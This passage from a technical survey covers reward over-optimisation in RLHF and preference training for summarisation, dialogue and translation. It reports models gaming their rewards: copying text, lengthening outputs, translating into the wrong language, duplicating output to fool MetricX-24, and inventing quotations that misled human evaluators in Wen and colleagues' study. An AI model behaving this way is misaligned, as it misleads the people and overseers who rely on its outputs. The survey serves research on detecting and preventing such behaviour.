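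Capping the reward would prevent the problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which gives a larger penalty for making rare outputs common. In the example above, the order-2 Rényi divergence is about 4.6 whether t is a thousand or a million. The paper proves, for tails somewhat lighter than those in the example, that limiting Rényi divergence prevents unbounded inflation of the score, although a bounded score can still be wrong.

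### More comparisons and fresh labels

More comparisons should allow safer optimisation, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled the problem as picking the best of many normally distributed options using noisy comparisons. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes about log M, the comparisons can't identify better answers, and moving further only risks over-optimisation. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

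Aouad and colleagues checked this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Their formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward for the smallest proxy, but plain log M explained 99.0%. The experiment therefore shows strongly diminishing returns but does not establish the exact formula. It reweighted or selected existing answers rather than training a language model.

Developers can also collect new labels during training, so that the reward model learns from the language model's current answers. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gold reward. Each doubling of the number of rounds would therefore add the same amount. They assumed, but did not test, that α and β stay the same in every round.

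Wang and colleagues tested spot checks, in which they replaced the proxy score of a random share of training answers with the gold score, minus a penalty if the proxy had overrated the answer by too much. Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones. With the expected penalty held constant, checking 20% of answers instead of 2% raised the win rate by about 4 percentage points. But their main runs generated 307,200 answers each, so checking 20% by hand would take about 61,000 human judgements per run.

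### Ensembles of reward models

Another remedy is to train several reward models and hope that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

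mean − λ · variance

Suppose the five models score a bad answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score a decent answer 1.5. The bad answer ranks higher by mean score, 2 to 1.5, but the decent one ranks higher by lowest score, 1.5 to 1. The decent answer also ranks higher under the disagreement penalty with λ = 0.5, which reduces the bad answer's score to 0.

In their simulation, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the gold labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. With best-of-n, the two cautious methods avoided over-optimisation entirely, while taking the mean did not. With reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

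Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using comparisons made by people. Ensembles helped most when their members' training differed from the first stage onwards. On Reddit summaries, outputs chosen with such an ensemble scored higher than the starting model's outputs 90% of the time under a larger reward model, compared with 85.3% for outputs chosen with a single reward model.

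Errors that every member shared remained. The share of dialogue answers containing lists rose to about 50%, against about 8% in the human comparisons. Reddit summaries doubled in length. News summaries optimised for factual consistency became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary of the water notice could likewise score higher by omitting the date until which residents must boil their water.

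The arithmetic of averaging explains why adding members doesn't solve this. If J reward models have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their mean error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With five models and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.6σ², and no number of extra models can bring it below 0.5σ².

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an ensemble's scores alone cannot reveal an error its reward models share. Five reward models might all give a long summary a 2 because it deserves a 2, or because it deserves a 1 and they all overrate it by a point for its length. Telling these cases apart requires an outside measure of quality, but that measure's own errors look exactly like errors shared by the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab recommend using two outside measures that work differently, such as an exact checker and a separate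 judge.

### Errors the simulated human shares

The same problem affects the simulations, because their outside measure is another model. In Eisenstein and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the ensemble detected less over-optimisation than a general language model that had not been trained on them. Wang and colleagues averaged two gold models and checked them against language models from other families. These agreed with the gold models on about 85% to 87% of pairs, but no person judged the answers.

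Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their curves measure the gap between the proxy and the gold labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. If annotators mistake a confident tone for accuracy, as the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study did, a gold model trained on their choices can also score confident answers too highly. Optimisation could then produce confident falsehoods while both the proxy and gold scores rose, and the simulation would record an improvement.

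Researchers have also measured the hump outside simulation, using human judges of summaries, and translation models can exploit automatic metrics in a similar way. But developers can't use values of α and β fitted to a gold model to decide when to stop training a model for real users.

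## Training experiments in summarisation and dialogue

Researchers can test directly whether preference optimisation helps by asking people to compare a model's outputs from before and after the training. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the best-known experiments of this kind between 2019 and 2022. Their models were far weaker than today's, but later researchers kept reusing the data.

### A summariser that learned to copy

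Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human labels for each dataset. Three labellers then compared pairs of summaries, and the table shows how often the majority chose the trained model's summary.

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The starting model | 96% | 91% |
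| A model fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

The model that achieved the high win rates over human-written summaries copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles.

Copying did make the summaries faithful. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate. For the model fine-tuned on human-written summaries, only 8 and 19 were accurate, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped names. Labellers may have looked for copied text as a shortcut, which would have led them to accurate summaries, though not necessarily to ones that included the most important sentences.

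A model trained first on human-written summaries and then on human choices scored higher than the copier on ROUGE, but labellers preferred the copier 80% of the time on Reddit and 74% on news. The copier also did better on the accuracy check, where only 11 of the other model's 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of its 30 news summaries were accurate.

On Reddit posts, human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on 60,000 labels to those from the model trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues attributed this to noise, and it would be odd if more feedback really made the summaries worse.

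### Closer supervision of the labellers

Ziegler and colleagues collected labels continuously during training, so by the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) instead sent out comparisons in large batches. They also gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and commented regularly on their work.

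In the earlier study, labellers agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with each other, but in the new study they agreed about as often. When choosing one of four Reddit summaries in the earlier study, researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with labellers only 46% of the time. In the new study, which used pairs, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with labellers 77% of the time. The percentages aren't comparable across studies, because guessing would give 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two.

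Stiennon and colleagues asked which summary would better convey the post to someone who could not read it. The resident who sees only a summary of the water notice is in the same position.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" used Reddit posts that came with the posters' own summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large but fine-tuned only on the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. For a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, it was about 70%.

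The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which raised their win rates. Adjusting for length lowered the larger model's win rate to about 65%. Length accounted for roughly a third of its lead over a fine-tuned model of the same size.

Labellers also rated the summaries from 1 to 7. They gave an overall 7 to 45% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, 20% of those from the fine-tuned model and 23% of those written by the posters. The RLHF model improved on the fine-tuned model most in coverage of the important points, but also in accuracy and coherence.

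The same model also did well on news articles, which its RLHF training had not included. Its ratings nearly matched those of an equally large model fine-tuned on news summaries, even though its summaries were about half as long.

These results are less impressive than they look. The posters' own summaries were a weak baseline, since labellers gave fewer than a quarter of them full marks. The labelling also took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality example summaries for the fine-tuned model to learn from, so some of the advantage may come from better human data rather than from RLHF.

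*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) shows that RLHF is not the only way to turn human feedback into better summaries. It describes a model fine-tuned on summaries that had been revised in response to people's written comments, a method that needed only 100 samples of such feedback. Human evaluators preferred this model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 35% for InstructGPT and 19% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was a general assistant rather than a dedicated summariser, so its 35% does not contradict the higher win rates in Stiennon and colleagues' study.

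### When optimisation continued

Stiennon and colleagues also measured over-optimisation using human judges instead of a gold reward model. They trained a series of models against an earlier version of their reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and labellers compared the resulting summaries with the posters' own. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made labellers prefer them less, even though the reward model predicted that preference would keep rising. Eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

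At the far end of the range, one model reached a KL divergence of 250. Spread over a summary of at most 48 tokens, that makes a typical token around 180 times as probable under the trained model as under the starting model. A developer who looked at a few outputs would presumably notice something wrong long before that point, but a slight decline just past the peak would be much harder to spot.

On news summaries, the reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). It chose the original summary over a version with the participants' roles reversed 97.2% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators.

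Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to optimise ROUGE and several reward models separately. ROUGE was a worse target than the reward models, because human preference peaked earlier and at a much lower level.

ROUGE also became less useful as the summaries improved. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from the fine-tuned models, but only about 50% (chance level) of pairs from the RLHF model.

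### Helpful and harmless answers

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) treated safety as a separate goal in their dialogue experiments for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowd workers chatted with Anthropic's models and saw two replies at each turn. Some asked for help with ordinary text tasks and chose the better reply. Others tried to provoke the model, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

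The two sets of choices conflicted so sharply that a reward model trained on only one did much worse than chance on the other. If a user asks how to rob a bank, a reward model trained only on helpfulness will tend to score a plan above a refusal, because the plan addresses the request. One trained only on harmlessness may score a polite refusal higher even when the user has asked for help with a cover letter.

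A reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data could learn when each quality mattered, and larger reward models were less sensitive to the proportions of the two. Crowd workers found the assistant trained only for helpfulness far easier to provoke into harmful replies. Training on both kinds of data produced an assistant that was much less harmful and still very helpful.

In another test, Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose high-quality assistant replies. Crowd workers preferred the model's replies to theirs about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues advise caution because the test was not adversarial and may not represent real-world tasks. As in Ziegler and colleagues' study, another weakness is that crowd workers both provided the training signal and judged the replies.

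Bai and colleagues collected their harmlessness data by having people choose the more harmful reply at each turn, which steers the conversation towards worse behaviour. This is a good way to explore what can go wrong, but they think it is probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. A model could learn from such data that a curt refusal and a thoughtful answer are both better than a robbery plan, without learning whether people prefer the refusal or the answer.

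Later work replaced some human judgements with feedback from an AI. *Constitutional AI* (2022) started with assistants trained on human choices about helpfulness alone, then used AI feedback to train them to be harmless. For comparison, it also trained assistants on human feedback about both helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Attempts to ease the conflict

Simply pooling helpfulness and safety data can leave a model both unhelpful and unsafe. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, where a model trained with DPO on such a mixture refused a harmless request to write code but still produced harmful content for another prompt.

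Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2024) trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score safety, then uses both scores in reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues regard methods of this kind as successful but expensive, because the safety model needs many unsafe answers from the particular language model being trained, and people have to provoke those answers.

Their own method, BFPO, avoids reinforcement learning. It takes pairs of answers, along with a label for which is more helpful and a label for whether each is safe. These labels set a target for how far training should shift the odds towards the more helpful answer:

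target = (3/2 · safety of the more helpful answer − 1/2 · safety of the less helpful answer) / τ

Safety is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. τ plays the same role as β in the RLHF objective. The loss is the squared difference between the target and the actual change in the log odds. The table shows the four cases for τ = 1.

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Target | Change in the odds of the more helpful answer |
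| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.5 | 4.5 times |
| Safe | Safe | 1 | 2.7 times |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0 | none |
| Unsafe | Safe | −0.5 | 0.6 times |

Helpfulness therefore counts in an answer's favour only if the answer is safe. An extra constant can move the third case below zero, so that the model learns to prefer the less informative of two dangerous answers.

Zhang and colleagues report that BFPO made open models 15% more harmless with a public dataset, and 13% more harmless with only 1,500 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. In both cases the models stayed as helpful. These figures are scores on a benchmark the researchers assembled themselves, so they don't measure whether users would find the models safer or notice more refusals. The method depends on safety labels, which can come from an automatic classifier. If the classifier wrongly marks a frank medical answer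 as unsafe, BFPO will teach the model to avoid it.

### What InstructGPT lost in translation

Preference optimisation can also damage abilities that the labellers are not judging. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including one for translation from French to English. People who rate answers to everyday requests are unlikely to notice that the model has become worse at translating.

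Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing the original kind of training into the reinforcement learning. In effect, they added a term to the RLHF objective:

γ · average of log π(ordinary text)

This term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well, and γ sets its weight. A KL penalty, by contrast, limits change only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning.

The translation benchmark used BLEU, so part of the drop could reflect a change in wording rather than in meaning. Translators would need to compare the outputs to determine how much.

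Bai and colleagues got more favourable results without mixing ordinary text into the training. RLHF made their small models worse on most benchmarks, but their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when tested without examples and did about as well as before with them. Model size alone can't explain the difference between the two studies, because InstructGPT's largest version was bigger than any of these models. The benchmarks also differed, and Bai and colleagues' main set did not include translation. They checked summarisation by testing reward models, not by having people read summaries, and found that a reward model trained on both dialogue and summary comparisons was as accurate as separate ones.

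### Answers that convinced people without being right

All of these experiments relied on preferences, which can't reveal an error that the annotators miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, chose tasks with known answers so that they could measure approval and correctness separately.

In the main task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to decide which answer was correct. These evaluators had three minutes and earned twice as much for a correct decision. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

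Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks the students tended to run.

RLHF raised approval by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the questions and by 14.3 points on programming, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators also became worse at judging the outputs.

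| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and on programming they ran slightly more tests after it.

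The model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, some of that evidence was nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards it argued more consistently. In one case it made up quotations containing economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. So the problem came from what the reward measured rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

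### The dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026) that the training setup made the original result almost inevitable. They found in the published code that the model received only about the first 482 tokens of each passage. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without the passage.

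The model had no way to find the right answer and no penalty for a wrong one, so it could improve its score only by sounding more convincing. This is like training a summariser on the first tenth of every public notice and having the summaries rated by people who had never seen the notices. Chandna and colleagues also noticed that after training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

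They then repeated the training with the general reward model, gave both models the full passage, and switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. This is strong evidence that RLHF can teach a model to give correct answers when it is capable of producing them and the reward model has enough information to recognise them.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and they retrained in only one of the three settings, so their work is weaker evidence about whether people would be misled. About 30% of the problem descriptions in the programming task had lost some text. This is a less serious flaw, and Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if it explained most of the effect in that task.

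They also ran a version with the newer model that used the shortened passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer saw reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls. So the missing text cannot fully explain the original fall in accuracy. Their definition also excludes a model that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat, which is closer to what Wen and colleagues originally reported.

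Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate supervisors who have no time to check a long source. But the original paper mentioned neither condition and presented its setup as standard practice.

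The study shows what can happen when judges cannot check an answer against its source. Annotators may be unable to check a summary if they skim a long document, or a translation if they don't know the source language. The critics are right, though, that the study cannot show how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models.

### GPT-4 in place of people

Many later papers on training methods report no new human judgements. They train models on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit comparisons (usually called TL;DR) and Bai and colleagues' dialogues (HH), and use GPT-4 to judge which outputs are better. This is cheap and lets researchers compare dozens of models in a single table.

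*Self-supervised Preference Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical experiment. Its method, SPO, combines the usual DPO loss with a second task, in which key phrases are deleted from answers and the model learns to recognise how much is missing. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with the posters' own, and its dialogue replies with those that crowd workers had preferred in Bai and colleagues' data. For a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, SPO raised the win rate from 81.0% to 83.6% on summaries and from 59.3% to 62.1% on dialogue.

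These win rates can't be compared directly with those of Stiennon and colleagues, because GPT-4 judged these outputs and people judged theirs. A win rate of 83.6% therefore doesn't show that the model would beat their 6.7-billion-parameter model from 2020, which won about 70% of the time. Even a judge that usually agrees with people might not do so when two methods differ by only two or three points, especially if the new method also changes the length or tone of the answers.

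Both datasets also set a fairly low standard by now, and gains on them may not carry over to other prompts. When Li and colleagues trained a model on the HH dialogues and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate set of instructions, SPO raised the win rate only from 2.91% to 3.03%. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 5.20% to 5.65%. The gain was larger on MT-Bench, another test of dialogue, where the average score rose from 2.98 to 4.51.

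The judge's instructions can also replace one idea of quality with another. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes prompts for several tasks, with the summarisation prompt adapted from Stiennon and colleagues. For harmlessness, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reply is offensive, assists a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice carelessly. For answers to questions on Reddit, it predicts which one readers would upvote, with a reminder in the prompt that people often upvote what they find entertaining. A model that does well on this last test may please Reddit users, but nobody has checked whether its answers would help the person who asked.

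## Training experiments in translation

In translation, the training signal usually comes from a trained metric, whereas in the summarisation and dialogue experiments it began with people choosing between outputs. Only someone who knows both languages can compare two translations properly, so human preference data are scarce. Metrics such as COMET and MetricX have been trained on human ratings and can serve as reward models. Developers often then report results on the same metric or a closely related one. A reported gain is therefore more credible if people, an unrelated metric or an LLM judge confirmed it.

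### One step of contrastive preference optimisation

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate human translations, including their faults. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) introduces CPO, a method intended to make a model translate better than its human references. CPO trains the model on a better and a worse translation of the same sentence.

They collected three translations of each sentence: the human reference, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA-13B-LoRA, the model they were about to train. Two quality estimation metrics, XCOMET and a large version of CometKiwi called KIWI-XXL, scored all three. The translation with the highest average became the winner and the one with the lowest became the loser. They discarded the third. With invented scores, a line from a Spanish water notice might give this:

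| Translation | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET | Average | Role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference: "Boil tap water until Friday." | 84 | 90 | 87 | Loser |
| GPT-4: "Please boil your tap water until Friday." | 91 | 95 | 93 | Winner |
| ALMA: "Boil the tap water until Friday." | 88 | 92 | 90 | Discarded |

Nothing is wrong with the reference here, but training would push the model away from it and towards GPT-4's wording.

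If w is the winner and l the loser, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β log π(w) − β log π(l) ) − log π(w)

The first term is the DPO loss without π₀. Xu and colleagues replace the starting model with one that gives every output the same probability. Those probabilities cancel out, so the computer needs to hold only one model in memory. The second term rewards the model for making the winner more probable.

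That second term addresses the weakness of DPO seen earlier, where training cut the winner's probability from 0.10 to 0.05 and the loser's from 0.10 to 0.01. With β at 0.1, the first term of the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62, but the second rises from 2.30 to 3.00, so CPO discourages the change. The drawbacks are that the model learns to imitate the translations that scored best on the metrics, whatever their faults, and that nothing in the loss keeps it close to the model it started from.

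Xu and colleagues justify using machine translations as the preferred examples in training pairs by showing that they often score higher than the references. On FLORES-200, a standard set of translated sentences, ALMA's translations into English scored higher than the reference 73% of the time on KIWI-XXL and 60% on XCOMET. For translations from English into other languages, the figures were 42% and 35%. These results come from the same metrics that were used to choose the training pairs, not from human judgement.

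In one example from Xu and colleagues, the English reference reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years." GPT-4, working from the Chinese, wrote that Martelly had been selected for Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council for the fifth time. They call the reference flawed because it doesn't spell out the council's name. But FLORES-200 was built from English text, so the English "reference" is actually the original. Michel Martelly was Haiti's president, not a member of the council. The Chinese translation introduced the mistake, and GPT-4 translated it faithfully. This may partly explain why models beat the references much more often when translating into English.

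The training set contained about 20,000 sentences with pairs chosen using metrics, plus about 1,000 human-labelled pairs covering only two translation directions. Xu and colleagues report that the resulting model matches or beats GPT-4 and the winners of WMT competitions. Their main comparison averages three quality estimation metrics. Two of these were also used to choose the training pairs, and the third is an earlier version of CometKiwi.

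### Checking a metric with its relatives

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem metric interference and measure it in two settings. It occurs when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to shape a system's output and to evaluate it.

In the first experiment, small models were trained on 80,000 examples that different metrics had selected from a pool of 10 million. By most metrics, these models did better than models trained on randomly selected examples. But for English–Chinese, the model trained on each metric's selection scored highest on that same metric, so the scores could not show which selection was best.

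The second setting was minimum Bayes risk decoding, which generates several translations with a model and uses a metric to select the one that best matches the others. The effect was stronger here. The table gives the English–Chinese scores for one model with 20 candidates to choose from.

| How the system chose its output | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
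| Picked by COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| Picked by BLEURT (another trained metric) | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

A COMET gain of over one point would normally suggest that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. Every other score in the COMET row fell.

Falling overlap scores alone would not prove much, because good rewording also lowers them. Pombal and colleagues also compared COMET with the human scores from WMT24 and found the same distortion. Relative to the human scores, COMET scores were too high for a system that had used COMET for decoding.

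A different trained metric is not a reliable check either. COMET and BLEURT scores for individual translations correlate at 0.75, probably because the two metrics were trained on similar data. Selecting translations with one metric improved the other's score in three of the four directions tested, with English–Chinese the exception. LLM judges had the same weakness, as selecting translations with Prometheus 2 or InstructScore raised that judge's own score but lowered COMET and chrF scores.

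Pombal and colleagues propose a method for correcting the scores of a compromised metric. It learns from unaffected systems how that metric normally relates to several other metrics, then predicts what the scores should have been. Against human judgements from WMT24, the corrected scores ranked systems and translations more accurately than leading metrics did in most language pairs.

They did not test preference optimisation. They group it with data selection as indirect interference, which they expect to distort scores less than choosing outputs directly. This expectation seems reasonable for light training on fixed pairs, but it would be a bad assumption about reinforcement learning, which can optimise a metric until the output is no longer a translation.

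### A perfect score in the wrong language

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve translation for languages with few existing translations. They had no reference translations, so they had to use quality estimation as the reward, and they chose MetricX-24. They reversed its sign, so that 0 is perfect and −25 is the worst possible score.

MetricX gave good scores to several outputs that any bilingual reader would reject.

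| Requested translation | What the output was | MetricX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French to German | An Italian translation | −0.35 |
| English to Chinese | An English paraphrase | −0.66 |
| English to Spanish | A Portuguese translation | −1.85 |
| English to Spanish | Spanish, with added claims about treating tuberculosis | −3.11 |

MetricX scores the output against the source but cannot reliably detect which language the user asked for. The Italian sentence may well be a good translation, but the user asked for German.

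Before reinforcement learning, LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca used the wrong language 7.7% of the time. After reinforcement learning on MetricX alone, it did so 92.4% of the time. These figures come from a language-identification program, so they do not depend on another quality metric.

A much smaller model learned to exploit MetricX-24 by writing its translation twice. MetricX-24 receives the source, the translation and any reference as one input, so it treated the second copy as a reference that the first matched perfectly. The model did this in every case, though the larger models did not.

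A developer who checked only with a similar metric could have missed the collapse. In one example, XCOMET gave 97.9 out of 100 to a Korean translation that should have been in Chinese. Liu and colleagues therefore gave any output in the wrong language the minimum score when they used trained metrics for evaluation. With this penalty, the model trained on MetricX alone scored almost zero.

### Fluent translations with something missing

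A language check would not catch a single missing word, even an important one. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *M²PO* that quality estimation often scores well-formed sentences above faithful ones when only part of the meaning is wrong.

One German example tells people to recycle only completely emptied containers. A translation with "emptied containers" but without "only" scored 69 on KIWI-XXL. Another kept "only" but also left out "completely", and it scored 45. In a Chinese example, a translation that left the English word "evacuated" untranslated scored 80, while a fully translated version scored 74.

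Individual examples can mislead, so Wang and colleagues also used HalOmi, a dataset in which people had labelled invented and missing content. KIWI-XXL scores averaged 64 for translations with no omissions, 36 for those with partial omissions and 9 for those that omitted everything. The metric therefore penalises omissions on average, but scores in the middle range vary so much that a flawed translation can still score higher than a sound one.

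The correlation between KIWI-XXL and the human omission labels was 0.54 with partial omissions included and 0.66 without them. Some of this gap would appear with any metric, because removing partial omissions leaves only the easy cases at the extremes. The correlation for a Gemini 2.0 Flash score, which estimates how much of the source a translation covers, was also lower with partial omissions included (0.72 against 0.80). KIWI-XXL's weakness on partial omissions is real and matters when a metric is used to choose between several fluent candidates, but Wang and colleagues' term for it, a "blind spot", is too strong.

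CPO could make the problem worse in two ways. It may choose the incomplete translation as the preferred one, and it discards translations that score between the best and the worst, where Wang and colleagues expect to find many partial errors.

### Adding checks to the reward

Both teams kept the metric and added checks for what it missed. Liu and colleagues' method, WALAR, gives any output in the wrong language a reward of −25. Otherwise the reward is

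MetricX score + 20 · F1

F1 measures how well the words of the source and the translation match up. A program pairs words with similar meanings, then calculates precision (the share of translated words that have a match in the source) and recall (the share of source words that have a match in the translation):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If a translation covers only half of a notice but adds nothing, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The reward is 6.7 points lower than for full coverage. Padding also lowers the reward, by reducing precision. But the check measures coverage rather than meaning, so mistranslating "until Friday" as "from Friday" might lower the reward very little.

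The training reduced wrong-language output to 4.4% and average length to 65 tokens, close to the references' 62. Across 1,414 translation directions, the average score from Gemini 3 Flash, an LLM judge given the references, rose from 57 to 67. A version of BLEU based on word pieces (spBLEU) rose from 17.3 to 19.5. Some of the gain in Gemini's scores probably came from the drop in wrong-language outputs, which received the minimum score.

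The metrics gave conflicting results on whether the word check helped. For translation into the main test languages, XCOMET was slightly higher for the version without it (73.0 against 72.4), while spBLEU was much higher for the version with it (20.9 against 13.7). Liu and colleagues trusted spBLEU, arguing that training against one neural metric can inflate others. The output lengths support their choice, as translations from the version without the word check averaged 79 tokens, so spBLEU was probably the better guide here despite being the cruder metric.

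M²PO adds a faithfulness check to KIWI-XXL. GPT-4o-mini assigns each translation one of four grades, and M²PO multiplies the KIWI-XXL score by 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1 according to the grade. The score for the sentence containing "evacuated" drops from 80 to 24, well below the correct version's 74. The score for the recycling instruction without "only" drops from 69 to 49, still above the better translation's 45.

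The full method also uses the model's confidence in each translation and trains on more pairs than CPO. It ranks eight candidates, then pairs the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. This keeps the middling translations that CPO discards.

Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to check the results on WMT23. About 6.1% of translations from a model trained with ordinary CPO fell in the range where partial errors are common, compared with 3.0% for M²PO. When M²PO was trained without the faithfulness grades, its average coverage was slightly lower than ordinary CPO's, although its XCOMET score was higher. This suggests that the grades caused the gain in faithfulness, at least as measured by an LLM judge.

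### When the reference is out of date

References can also be misleading when they are edited output from an older translation system. Companies often pay translators to correct machine output, a practice called post-editing. The corrections are useful preference data because the edited text is preferred to the raw output. But collecting new edits for every model is expensive, so a newer model may have to learn from edits of translations worse than its own.

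Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) studied this at Amazon in *StalePO*, using a 120-billion-parameter model. The old English–Hindi post-edits had a better style than the new model's output but were generally worse in other respects. They also stayed close to the old system's wording, with 55% more similar to the old output and only 24% more similar to the new model's.

Imitating such edits, as CPO does with its winners, would teach the new model old habits. StalePO tries to learn what the edits changed without copying them. Leaving aside a term that limits changes at each token, its preference loss is

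loss = σ(r(w)) − σ( r(w) − r(l) )

where r(y) is β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), as in DPO. Suppose r is 1 for the edited text and −1 for the raw output. The loss is then 0.73 − 0.88 = −0.15. If r is −1 and −3 instead, the gap is the same but the loss is lower, at −0.61. Training therefore tends to make both old translations less likely, and the raw output most of all. A separate penalty applies if the new model's own original translation becomes less likely.

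The table compares overlap with old post-edits, COMET scores against the same post-edits, and results from an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge applied seven pass-or-fail checks based on MQM, covering qualities such as accuracy, fluency and company style. The last column shows the change in the share of translations that passed all seven.

| Training | BLEU | COMET | Change in full passes (percentage points) |
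| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.4 | 83.6 | – |
| Imitating the post-edits | 45.8 | 83.7 | +1.8 |
| DPO | 39.1 | 83.8 | −0.4 |
| StalePO without the token-level limit | 41.0 | 83.1 | +7.4 |
| StalePO | 36.4 | 82.9 | +14.9 |

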